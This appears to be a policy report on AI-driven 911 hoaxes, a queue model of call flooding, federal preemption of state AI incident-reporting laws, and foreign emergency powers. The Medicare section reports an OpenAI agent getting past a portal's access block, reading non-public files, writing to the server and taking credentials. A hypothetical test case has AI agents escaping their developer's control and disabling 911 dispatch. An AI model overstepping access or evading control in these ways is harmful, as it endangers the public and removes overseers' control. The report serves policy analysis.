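Most entries in this table are inferences from what the tools can do. KBIA's *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* (2026) reports that Brandon May, a forensic psychologist, said he could clone his own voice for less than $20. But hoaxers could already hire people cheaply to lie before voice cloning, so AI has probably changed the volume and realism of hoaxes more than their cost.

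### Synthetic voices

Hoaxers were using synthetic voices by early 2023. Vice reviewed recordings from a hoaxer known as Torswats, who charged $75 to close a school and $50 for a call that would lead police to handcuff a victim and search the house. The voice sounded artificial, but it was unclear whether AI or other speech software had produced it.

The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) gives the fullest recent figures on swatting, from a survey the Alliance ran with APCO International, an association of emergency communications staff. Motorola Solutions, which sells equipment to 911 centres, runs the Alliance. Of 766 respondents, 641 had dealt with at least one swatting incident in the past year, and 68 of those had dealt with more than ten. Respondents volunteered, so the survey may overstate how common swatting is.

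The report's figures on AI are weaker. It counts 262 "instances" of AI-generated voices, which would be 34 percent of respondents if each reported one. KBIA, covering the same survey, says about 14 percent were targeted with AI tools. Neither figure appears to rest on forensic tests. The report describes a robotic tone, flat delivery or odd phrasing as typical signs of an AI voice, but older speech software could also produce these. Call-takers who relied on them would miss the best fakes, which now include pauses and "uh".

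Two bomb threats in 2026 reportedly involved AI-generated voices. The Public Safety Threat Alliance, citing a fusion centre in Northern California, reports that in March a caller with an AI-generated voice demanded $10,000 from a police dispatch centre and threatened to set off a bomb. In August someone used an AI-generated voice to make a bomb threat against Wheatland Union High School in Yuba County, California, according to KBIA. Police responded overnight and the school cancelled classes, but there was no bomb.

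AI use is much less certain in the best-known wave of hoaxes. Between 21 and 25 August 2025, callers reported gunmen at ten or more American universities, often with gunshot sounds in the background. The Center for Internet Security's *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports* attributes the calls to a group called Purgatory, which used internet telephone services. The Post Millennial says the Center found that AI produced the gunfire and screams, but the Center's own account does not mention AI.

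There is good evidence that a person made at least some of the calls. Researchers at GPAHE, a group that monitors extremism, listened in an online chat as a man told Bucknell University's security office that he could see someone with a rifle. The researchers immediately warned the university that it was a hoax. The man also called police departments in Michigan, which realised the calls were false. In some of those calls he played a recorded shotgun blast, which does not require AI. Federal prosecutors have since charged a juvenile over the wider campaign.

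Nobody has a reliable national count of swatting, with or without AI. Fox News' *'Swatting' gets a terrifying new update* reports that the FBI set up a database in 2023 and recorded more than 200 incidents in its first months. That was probably a small fraction of the total, since the Public Safety Threat Alliance counts more than 850 verified swatting calls to schools alone in the 2023–24 school year.

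### When the caller is honest

In autumn 2025, people began using AI image tools to add a "homeless man" to photographs of their homes, then sent the pictures to relatives and filmed the reactions. Some relatives called 911. Police1 reported that police in Round Rock, Texas, received two such calls. *Police departments issue warnings on AI 'homeless man' prank* (Najib, 2025) reports that police in Salem, Massachusetts, investigated three incidents. AI use is certain in these cases because the prank consists of making the image.

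In these cases the caller is frightened, uses a real phone and gives a real address, so training call-takers to recognise a liar would not help. Police in Yonkers, New York, warned that officers might rush into a home to arrest an intruder who did not exist.

Fake voices can have the same effect. In September 2025 a woman in Lawrence, Kansas, told dispatchers that a man was holding a gun to her mother's head and demanding money. She had received a call from her mother's number and heard what sounded like her mother's voice. Officers tracked the mother's phone to a car and made a high-risk stop, in which officers draw their weapons. The mother was giving an acquaintance a lift. The City of Lawrence's *AI Voice Cloning Scams Hit Lawrence* (2025) treats the voice as an AI clone but gives no forensic evidence.

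An image can also disrupt public services without prompting a call to the police. After a small earthquake in north-west England in December 2025, a picture spread online that appeared to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains across the bridge for about 90 minutes, delaying 32 services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The bridge was intact. A government minister later called the picture AI-generated, but the law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) described its origin as unverified and AI use as only suspected. The earthquake made the picture plausible, and emergency managers should expect similar fakes after real disasters.

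### How a flood of calls delays real callers

Call flooding is the simplest of the three threats to model. Conduit Street's *Annual 9‑1‑1 Report Sounds National Alarm* (2025) cites an industry survey in which nearly 90 percent of centres had an outage in the past year. The survey attributes most of these outages to ageing hardware and call flooding but does not give separate figures for the two. One of the survey's publishers, Carbyne, sells emergency technology.

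Suppose a centre has six call-takers and an average call takes three minutes. Each call-taker can handle 20 calls an hour, so the centre can handle 120. It normally receives 50. Calls arrive at random, their lengths vary, and nobody hangs up while waiting. The standard formula for this kind of queue, called Erlang C, gives the chance that a caller has to wait. The average wait is then:

*chance of waiting × average call length ÷ average number of free call-takers*

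At 50 calls an hour, 2.5 call-takers are busy on average and 3.5 are free. About 4.7 percent of callers wait, so the average wait across all callers is 0.047 × 180 ÷ 3.5, or about 2 seconds. With 60 false calls added, only 0.5 call-takers are free on average.

| Calls per hour | Average number of free call-takers | Callers who wait | Average wait | Answered within 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
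| 50 (normal) | 3.5 | 5% | 2 seconds | 96% |
| 80 (30 false) | 2 | 28% | 26 seconds | 76% |
| 110 (60 false) | 0.5 | 78% | 4 minutes 41 seconds | 25% |
| 120 (70 false) | 0 | Nearly all, eventually | Keeps growing | Falls towards zero |

The normal case is realistic, since the 11 centres in King County, Washington, answered roughly 95 to 98 percent of calls within 15 to 20 seconds over the past year, according to King County's *911 Call Statistics*. The average wait would approach the figure in the table only if the flood lasted several hours. Real callers would also hang up, and many would redial.

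The average wait grows faster than the number of false calls. The first 30 false calls add about 24 seconds to the average wait, and the next 30 add more than four minutes. A centre that is short of staff reaches this sharp increase with fewer false calls. With five call-takers instead of six, it could handle only 100 calls an hour, so at 110 the queue would keep growing.

The length of the false calls matters as much as their number. If call-takers could recognise and end each one in 30 seconds, the average wait would stay at about five seconds even with 60 of them an hour. Call-takers can easily dismiss recorded messages that quickly. An AI voice that answers questions and sounds frightened could keep a call-taker busy for the full three minutes, so realism may be the most important thing AI adds to attacks that flood 911 with calls.

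### Defences, and the risk of disbelief

Calling back the displayed number is the simplest check. If the hoaxer has spoofed someone else's number, the person who answers will know nothing about the emergency. But the hoaxer may have used a disposable internet number that can't be called back, so it is often better to call the supposed scene on a number the centre already has, such as the one for a school's front office.

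**Caller authentication** lets phone companies attach a digital signature showing that a caller is entitled to use the number displayed. The FCC requires it on internet-based phone networks. It doesn't verify who is speaking or whether they are telling the truth. According to the Center for Internet Security, swatting groups often buy stolen internet phone accounts. A call from a stolen account could carry a valid signature.

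Many hoaxers also avoid dialling 911, because a 911 call gives the centre a location and other data. April Heinze of NENA, an association for 911 staff, told NPR that these callers usually phone a police department or courthouse, which then transfers them to the centre. Clearly marking transferred calls would be a cheap way to alert call-takers that the usual location data is missing.

**Rerouting** sends excess calls to another centre. If the flooded centre shared its queue with a neighbour of the same size receiving its normal 50 calls an hour, the average wait for both would fall to about six seconds. If both were flooded, the wait would be about two minutes. Newer internet-based 911 networks make rerouting easier, but no state has fully deployed one, according to Government Technology. The neighbour's staff must also be able to dispatch crews in the flooded centre's county, or at least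 reach someone who can.

Trained scepticism means asking detailed questions that a distant hoaxer would struggle to answer. APCO is developing questions whose answers an AI could not find in public records or on social media. But a visitor hiding in an unfamiliar building may not know the answers either.

Automatic detection has a similar problem. The Philippine interior department (DILG) claims in *Unified 911 Now Blocks AI and Robo Prank Calls* that its emergency system can filter AI-generated calls. Even an accurate filter could flag more real calls than fake ones if fakes were rare. Suppose one call in 1,000 is fake, and a filter catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of real calls. Out of 100,000 calls, it would flag 95 fakes and 999 real calls, so about 91 percent of the flagged calls would be real.

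A centre should therefore not withhold help because it suspects a call is fake. Heinze and Mel Maier, who runs APCO, told NPR that dispatchers will always treat a report of a threat to life as real. There appears to be no public case of a dispatcher dismissing a true call as an AI fake, but the risk will grow as hoaxes become more common. In Education Week's *'Swatting' Disrupts Schools. New Federal Guidance Shows How to Respond* (2026), school safety consultant Ken Trump warns against complacency after a hoax.

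If a dispatcher tells officers that the phone number looks false and the school office has heard nothing, they can still go at full speed but take more care before pointing weapons at whoever opens the door. Network Rail responded in much the same way at Lancaster, stopping trains and sending staff to inspect the bridge while it checked cameras, sensors and drivers' reports, according to *Railways*, the minister's written answer to Parliament (Hendy, 2025).

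### When many centres are hit at once

No single body is clearly responsible for coordinating the response to a mass attack on 911 centres. A state 911 office is best placed to arrange rerouting and tell other centres what to expect. The FBI investigates swatting with state and local police, and it would lead the search for whoever was behind a flood of calls. The FCC regulates the phone companies and receives their outage reports, but it does not run 911 centres. CISA could help if the attack also damaged a centre's computers.

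Reports of hoaxes seldom go beyond local investigators. In the APCO survey, 598 respondents reported incidents to local investigators, but only 152 told the FBI and 99 told a state homeland security office. The Public Safety Threat Alliance warns that one hoaxer could use the same internet phone number against five neighbouring counties before any of them noticed the connection. A national database, which 445 respondents wanted, would help investigators find patterns, but during an attack, a list of suspect numbers that a state office updated every few minutes would be more useful.

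Some warnings have come from people outside the 911 system. During the university hoaxes, analysts at MS-ISAC heard several calls as they happened and alerted police, and GPAHE did the same for Bucknell. Those warnings were possible because the hoaxers were showing off in online chats, which AI agents acting alone would have no reason to do.

In the test case, false calls would arrive while the dispatch software was already down. If working on paper lengthened the average call from three minutes to four, six call-takers could handle only 90 calls an hour. With 110 arriving, the queue would grow by about 20 callers every hour. Rerouting calls to neighbouring centres would help less than usual because those centres might have lost the same software.

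The developer could help more than any voice detector, because from day 2 its logs might show which phone accounts the agents had used. Phone companies could then block those accounts without anyone having to judge whether a caller sounded human. Cal OES should ask for a list of the accounts in its first conversation with the developer.

If the agents' false calls led armed police to injure somebody, the developer's duty to report could begin long before day 20.

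## Whether federal law could remove the states' role

Congress could stop states from requiring AI developers to report incidents, but it could not easily stop them from responding to incidents. So far it has done neither, and SB 53 remains in force. The main federal bills of 2026 would override state laws about how companies build AI models but leave in place most of the general powers that governors, attorneys general and 911 centres would use in an emergency. A state could therefore still have to deal with the damage from an incident after losing its right to be told the cause.

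### How Washington can limit state law

Under the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Washington can limit state AI laws in four main ways, and only the first two are preemption in the strict sense:

- **Express preemption:** Congress writes into a law which kinds of state rule it displaces.
- **Conflict preemption:** a court decides that a state rule cannot stand alongside federal law, because a company could not obey both or because the state rule would frustrate Congress's purpose.
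- **Conditions on funding:** Washington offers states money on terms that discourage certain laws. A state can keep its law by giving up the money.
- **Lawsuits:** the Justice Department asks a court to strike down a state law, or supports a company that is already suing. It must rely on the Constitution or on an existing federal law.

A president cannot preempt state law just by signing an executive order. The order can only direct federal agencies to use powers they already have.

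Federal law can preempt state rules by setting a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling forbids states to be stricter than the federal rule, while a floor displaces only weaker state rules. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports as a ceiling, New York could not enforce its 72-hour deadline. If the 15 days were a floor, New York could still enforce its deadline, and only longer state deadlines would be preempted.

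Congress also cannot order state officials to carry out a federal programme, a practice lawyers call commandeering. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that local police chiefs check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. The rule exists partly because, without it, voters might blame a sheriff for a policy that Congress had imposed, and Congress could make states pay for its programmes.

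Congress therefore could not make Cal OES staff a federal AI reporting desk, or make Vermont's 911 centres screen calls for synthetic voices. It could pay them to do so. But the rule would not protect SB 53 from a well-drafted preemption clause. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court explained that preemption must regulate private parties, not states. A clause that frees developers from state reporting duties would probably pass that test, even if its wording addresses states.

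### From the moratorium to the lawsuits

The first and broadest attempt to limit state AI laws came in 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz led a push for a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them. It would have covered laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and its supporters later offered to cut the period to five years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, forced the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

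President Trump then turned to executive action, ordering the Justice Department in December 2025 to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered "onerous" and to withhold some of the funding in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states that had them. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue. Trump also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*.

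The broadband condition is legally weak. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of a state's highway money if the state allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But conditions on federal money must be clear, relate to the money's purpose, and leave states a real choice. Broadband cables have little to do with AI safety reports, and the president, rather than Congress, imposed the condition. A similar condition on disaster preparedness grants would put more pressure on an emergency agency, though a federal judge has already rejected a condition on such grants that required help with immigration enforcement.

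The Justice Department set up its litigation task force in January 2026 and has since backed xAI against two states. In Colorado, it supported the company's challenge to a law on discrimination by AI systems. In Minnesota, xAI sued in July over a ban on AI tools that "nudify" images of people, arguing that the ban violates the right to free speech. The ban carries penalties of up to $500,000 and applies even if a company did not know what its users had made, according to *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

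On 18 August the department filed a statement of interest, a document that gives a court the government's views without making it a party to the case. The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law, but argued that the law went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. A state law is not invalid merely because it goes further than federal law, unless Congress has barred states from doing so. Press accounts of the two cases' outcomes conflict, so the cases are better evidence of what the department argues than of what courts accept.

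Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53 in court. Accounts of the federal campaign describe cases against Colorado and Minnesota but none against SB 53, although this does not prove that none exists. A claim of conflict preemption would be difficult for now because there is no federal reporting law for frontier AI that SB 53 could conflict with.

### The bills in Congress

In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers, as well as their zoning powers and the rules for their own use of AI. The framework also opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly. A law like this could end incident reporting to states without assigning a federal office to receive the reports.

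The **Great American AI Act** would preempt some state AI laws in exchange for federal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the discussion draft, dated 4 June. States could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to the text quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. "Development" means what a developer does before deployment, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The preemption and the draft's federal rules on transparency and audits would lapse after three years.

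Technology trade groups supported the draft, while unions and consumer organisations objected to the preemption clause. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, also opposed preemption, calling it a "non-starter".

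Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the **FRONTIER Act** (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would preempt state rules for AI developers only on disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. Unlike the June draft, it sets no end date for the preemption.

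Trahan has since been rewriting the bill to displace only less stringent state laws, so it would set a minimum standard for states instead of a maximum. Politico reported this in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also expand incident reporting. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

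The November elections improved the prospects of a floor. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and will hold 30 governorships. But the present Congress, with Republican majorities, sits until 3 January, when unfinished bills expire and Trahan would have to reintroduce hers. In the new Congress, Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. The elections make a ceiling less likely to pass Congress, but they do not stop the administration from suing states or attaching conditions to grants.

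### What would survive

The table applies the three versions to the state roles in an AI incident. The last column is based on a press report, so the final wording could change the answers.

| State role | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Reported redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring incident reports | Ends for models in training, unclear for released ones | Ends, or freezes at existing rules | Survives where at least as strict as the federal rule |
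| Shutdown order under general emergency powers | Probably survives | Probably survives, but demands for information may not | Probably survives |
| A new state law on AI shutdowns | Barred for models in training | Power to stop a model probably survives, but required outside testing does not | Probably survives if stricter |
| Attorney general's suit under consumer or nuisance law | Survives | Mostly survives | Mostly survives |
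| Utility orders | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| 911 operations | Survive | Survive | Survive |

**Incident reporting** is the role most at risk. The June draft exempts state laws on what happens at or after deployment, so California could argue that it may still require reports about a chatbot already on sale. That argument would be harder to make for agents in training, like those in the test case, or for summaries of a company's internal use of its models. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws do not neatly separate development from deployment. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also questions where the line would fall.

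The effect of the FRONTIER Act depends on what "new" means. No state could adopt or enforce a rule that "imposes new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new, since they have applied since January 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) weakens that argument, because it says the clause is aimed at SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. If California won the argument, it could keep SB 53 but could not adopt the wider reporting that its November report proposed.

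A federal floor could also displace SB 53's reporting rule, because the federal rule would be stricter. The FRONTIER Act sets a 72-hour deadline, compared with California's 15 days, and counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. California could still pass a stricter rule. Whole laws would be harder to compare, because a state law can be weaker in one respect and stronger in another. Illinois, for example, has a narrower definition but higher penalties for repeat violations.

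**Shutdown orders** would mostly survive because neither bill covers laws that apply to everyone, such as California's Emergency Services Act. But under the June draft, California could not create the dedicated shutdown power it wants for models still in training. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development. Section 8 makes that the only way for federal officials to stop a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but that limit does not apply to governors.

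A developer could still argue that a governor's order conflicted with the federal procedure, which normally includes notice and a chance to fix the problem. The bill's savings clause, which lists what states may still do, would not by itself defeat that argument, because the Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) that such a clause does not alone rule out conflict preemption.

Parts of an order might also count as incident reporting. In the test case, the governor would order the developer to stop the agents, which falls outside the three areas, but also to list every copy of the model and give a written account of what it had stopped. The savings clause protects "generally applicable" orders that do not target AI developers. The Emergency Services Act is generally applicable, but an order naming one AI company arguably is not. The state could therefore lose the power to demand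 the information it needs to check that its order has worked. Congress could prevent this by expressly protecting requests for information during a declared emergency.

**Attorneys general** could still enforce their states' general statutes, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms that the June draft also spares common-law remedies. California's suit against OpenAI could therefore continue under either bill. A court order requiring OpenAI to report future incidents to the state would be more doubtful under the FRONTIER Act. In return, the bill would let attorneys general who opt in receive the federal reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

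Utility orders and 911 operations are safe from federal preemption because they rest on laws about electricity, telephones and emergency services. Read literally, however, the FRONTIER Act could override California's requirement that driverless taxi companies report stoppages. Its definition of an AI developer covers any company that builds a model for its own use, and its incident-reporting clause covers incidents "involving an AI model", not only a frontier model. A court would probably reject that reading because the bill's headings refer to "frontier AI", but adding "frontier" before "AI model" in the clause would remove the doubt.

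### The test case under the FRONTIER Act

A federal law could give states less authority but better information. The developer in the test case learns on day 2 that it has lost control of its agents. Under SB 53, its report might not be due until day 35. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to tell a law enforcement agency by day 3, because the failure of 911 dispatch puts lives at imminent risk. It would also have to tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce by day 5. Vermont's attorney general could opt in to receive the reports, which SB 53 does not guarantee to Vermont.

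But the reports would go to attorneys general, not to emergency agencies, and the bill sets no deadline for passing them on. The day 3 report could go to a single police force. California might also be unable to enforce its rule for up to six months before the federal one worked, because the preemption clause has no delayed start date and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a way to receive reports. Congress could fix both problems by keeping state rules in force until the federal system opened and requiring that each report go to state emergency agencies at the same time as to Washington.

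### The argument for one national standard

**AI is a national market.** Obernolte and Trahan argue that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50. In an article quoted by DLA Piper, they write that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." The test case supports their argument, because Vermont has almost no authority over the developer. The best reply is that a national market justifies a federal rule for everyone but not a ban on stricter state rules, since a weaker law in California would not help Vermonters.

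**Federal agencies have the security expertise.** They can compare an incident with classified intelligence, while the governor's budget proposed only two positions for Cal OES's work on SB 53. According to the legal institute LawAI, Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model motivated her to support the June draft. Federal orders would also reach further. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order could bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer defy it, which might include the owner of the data centre in Texas.

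Much of this expertise is still only planned, though. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has about $10 million a year. The June draft would have authorised $100 million, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. Even a well-funded federal office could work alongside state reporting, just as the FBI and state police can investigate the same crime.

**Different state rules are too burdensome.** In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports both bills, warns that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the United States to fall behind China. For incident reporting, the current burden is small because the three state laws are nearly identical and federal equivalence could reduce the duplication. Supporters can answer that the danger lies in the next 47 laws, which might each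 define an incident differently.

Of the three arguments, only this one needs a federal ceiling on state requirements. It is a reasonable case for common definitions and a common reporting form, which states could adopt while keeping the right to receive reports. The case is weaker for barring a state from asking a company what happened after the company's AI agents disabled the state's 911 centres.

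### The argument for state authority

**There may be no federal substitute.** In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, calls state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress has stalled. The lack of a substitute was a decisive objection to the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked state rules without replacing them. It is much less persuasive against the FRONTIER Act, whose reporting rule is stronger than any state's. The concern there is reliability, since a future administration could understaff the new office or leave reports sent through its portal unread, and a state with no law of its own would have no alternative.

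**States and counties have to help the victims of an AI incident, whoever regulates the developer.** Supporters of preemption could reply that counties respond to chemical leaks without regulating how the plants are designed. That is fair, and it shows that local responders need information most. Federal law on chemical hazards requires companies to notify state and local emergency officials of serious releases. Neither AI bill contains an equivalent duty, so the comparison supports adding one before removing state reporting laws.

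**States can experiment**, and the federal bills have drawn on the results. The June draft copied California's 15-day deadline. Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act instead used 72 hours and a "reasonable belief" standard, as New York and Illinois do. It also required large developers to name three contacts, an idea from the same two states. If a federal ceiling based on California's law had taken effect in 2025, no state could have tried these improvements.

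The strongest reply is that a state's experiment with frontier AI affects people in other states. A company cannot easily train one model for California and another for Ohio, so the strictest state may set the rule for people who never voted for its legislators. This is a serious problem when states limit what a model can do, but much less of one when they require incident reports, because a company can send New York a report within 72 hours without changing the model that people in Ohio use.

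## How other countries divide emergency powers

Canada, Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, like the United States, leave most emergency work to lower levels of government. The five countries differ in when the national government may step in. An American president usually waits for a governor's request, while the British government may act over a devolved government's objection. Canada and Australia also faced serious AI cases in 2026, and in both countries the company involved knew of the problem weeks or months before any government did.

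| | Canada | Australia | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may declare an emergency? | Federal cabinet, provinces, municipalities | Governor-General on the prime minister's advice, and the states | Usually a district or large city | UK ministers, by making emergency regulations |
| Must the centre consult or get consent? | Must consult affected provinces, and needs one province's agreement if the effects are mainly there | Usually acts on a state's request, with exceptions | Needs a request, unless the danger covers more than one Land | Must consult devolved governments, unless it is too urgent |
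| Who may command a private company? | Federal cabinet or a province | Mainly the states, with federal powers over critical infrastructure | Mainly local and Land authorities | UK ministers |
| Who would receive an AI incident report? | No designated office | No designated office yet | The EU's AI Office | No designated office |

### Canada's duty to consult

Under Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988), a national emergency must either endanger Canadians and exceed a province's "capacity or authority", or threaten the country's sovereignty or security. It must also be impossible to deal with effectively under any other federal law.

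The Act has four categories of emergency. A failure of 911 dispatch would best fit a "public welfare emergency", which includes an accident that causes a serious breakdown in essential services. The unintended escape of AI agents is arguably an accident, so the Canadian definition suits the test case better than the American definition of a major disaster.

Before declaring an emergency under Canada's Emergencies Act, the federal cabinet must consult every province where the direct effects occur. If the effects are mainly in one province, cabinet can act only if that province says the emergency is beyond its capacity to handle. This in effect gives the province a veto, but no province has one when the effects are spread across several. Cabinet first used the Act in February 2022, against protesters who had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. Several premiers objected when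 the prime minister consulted them, but cabinet declared the emergency the same day.

The 2022 orders also put duties on private companies, freezing assets and compelling the disclosure of financial information, according to Law360 Canada's *DIVISION OF POWERS* (2026). But Lenczner Slaght's *Freedom Convoy* (2026) explains that in January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that the government had not been justified in using the Act. Future cabinets will probably be slower to use it as a result.

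The Act's powers are poorly suited to stopping an AI system. In a public welfare emergency, cabinet can requisition property and direct people to provide essential services they are competent to provide, for reasonable compensation. It could tell a software company's engineers to help restore dispatch, but the list of powers does not expressly include ordering a company to stop an activity. Cabinet can prohibit the use of specified property in a "public order emergency", but that category requires a threat to national security, such as espionage or political violence. The maximum penalty for violating an order in either category is a fine of C$5,000 and five years in prison.

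Canadian provinces would normally act first under their own laws. In British Columbia, a minister can declare a provincial state of emergency. Ontario's cabinet can require people to disclose information needed for the response, which would be useful if an AI developer withheld its logs.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a resident of the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had described scenes of gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. The company banned the account but told nobody in Canada, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning".

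On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at the local school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. It also found that she had evaded the ban by opening a second account, according to AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, though OpenAI presumably did not know this. If OpenAI had called in June 2025, the police would have learned about the conversations and could have considered them alongside the visits. Nobody can know whether that would have prevented the attack eight months later.

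Canada's federal government used political pressure. Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa (TAG24, *Canada summons OpenAI leadership to explain failure*). Two days after the meeting, and 16 days after the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI wrote to the government promising a direct contact for Canadian police. It said its new rules would have required it to report the shooter's account. These commitments came quickly, but they were not legally binding. In September, after a journalist reported that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to evade its safeguards, the government said the report raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*).

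The attorney general's ministry in **British Columbia** was exploring legal action against OpenAI by July (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). In September the province announced that it had sued the company in California. Attorney General Niki Sharma said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's independent privacy commissioner separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported on 30 October that the company had asked British Columbia's Supreme Court to review that order, so the commissioner's office was still trying to get the records more than eight months after the attack.

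### Australia's states and the national declaration

Australian states run their own disaster response. In Tasmania, for example, the premier declares a state of emergency and an official called the State Controller then gives the orders (Tasmanian Legal Handbook's *Laws Brought in under the Emergency Management Act*). In Victoria, a minister can control movement in a disaster area and suspend legal requirements that would slow an agency's response (Australian Emergency Law's *State of disaster declared in Victoria* (2020)).

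Australia's National Emergency Declaration Act 2020 lets the Governor-General, on the prime minister's advice, declare a national emergency for up to three months. A state usually requests the declaration, but the federal government can sometimes proceed without a state's consent. The declaration adds little power to act. According to Australian Emergency Law's *Federal parliament passes the National Emergency Declaration Bill 2020* (2020), it mainly lets federal ministers modify legal requirements, although the recommendations behind the Act had included a limited power to act without a state's request.

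A separate federal law on critical infrastructure is more relevant to a software failure. As a last resort during a serious cyber incident, the home affairs minister can authorise directions to the operator of a critical system. Such operators could include a company that processes data for state governments. This power would be much harder to apply to a foreign developer whose agents had attacked the system.

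### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent with reduced safeguards broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicines, and the portal had blocked its access to some information. The agent read non-public files and wrote files to the server. Investigators have found no sign that it reached patient records.

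The dates below come mainly from government emails and text messages tabled in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in San Francisco) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets the deputy prime minister but does not mention it |
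| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff first notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber centre |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| By 24 September | The premiers of New South Wales and Victoria learn that OpenAI's agents also used state sites, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |
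| 1 October | OpenAI tells New South Wales about a second breach, of a fire-history service |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney |

Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report, takes its account of the 1 September meeting from Guardian Australia. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) reports that the two premiers said they had heard from Albanese. OpenAI had identified the activity on their states' sites in mid-August, more than five weeks earlier. It told New South Wales about the second breach directly, and the state announced it the next day, according to Xinhua's *Australian state reports second OpenAI website breach* (2026).

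Early information about the incident was also wrong or incomplete. OpenAI said in its first email that there was no evidence the agent had accessed credentials, but later said the agent had retrieved some (IT-Online, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, initially said the agent had used the other sites only as a member of the public might. OpenAI later disclosed that the New South Wales crime statistics site had returned operational logs, and that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health system. A reporting law should therefore require a fast first notice followed by corrections, which SB 53 leaves optional.

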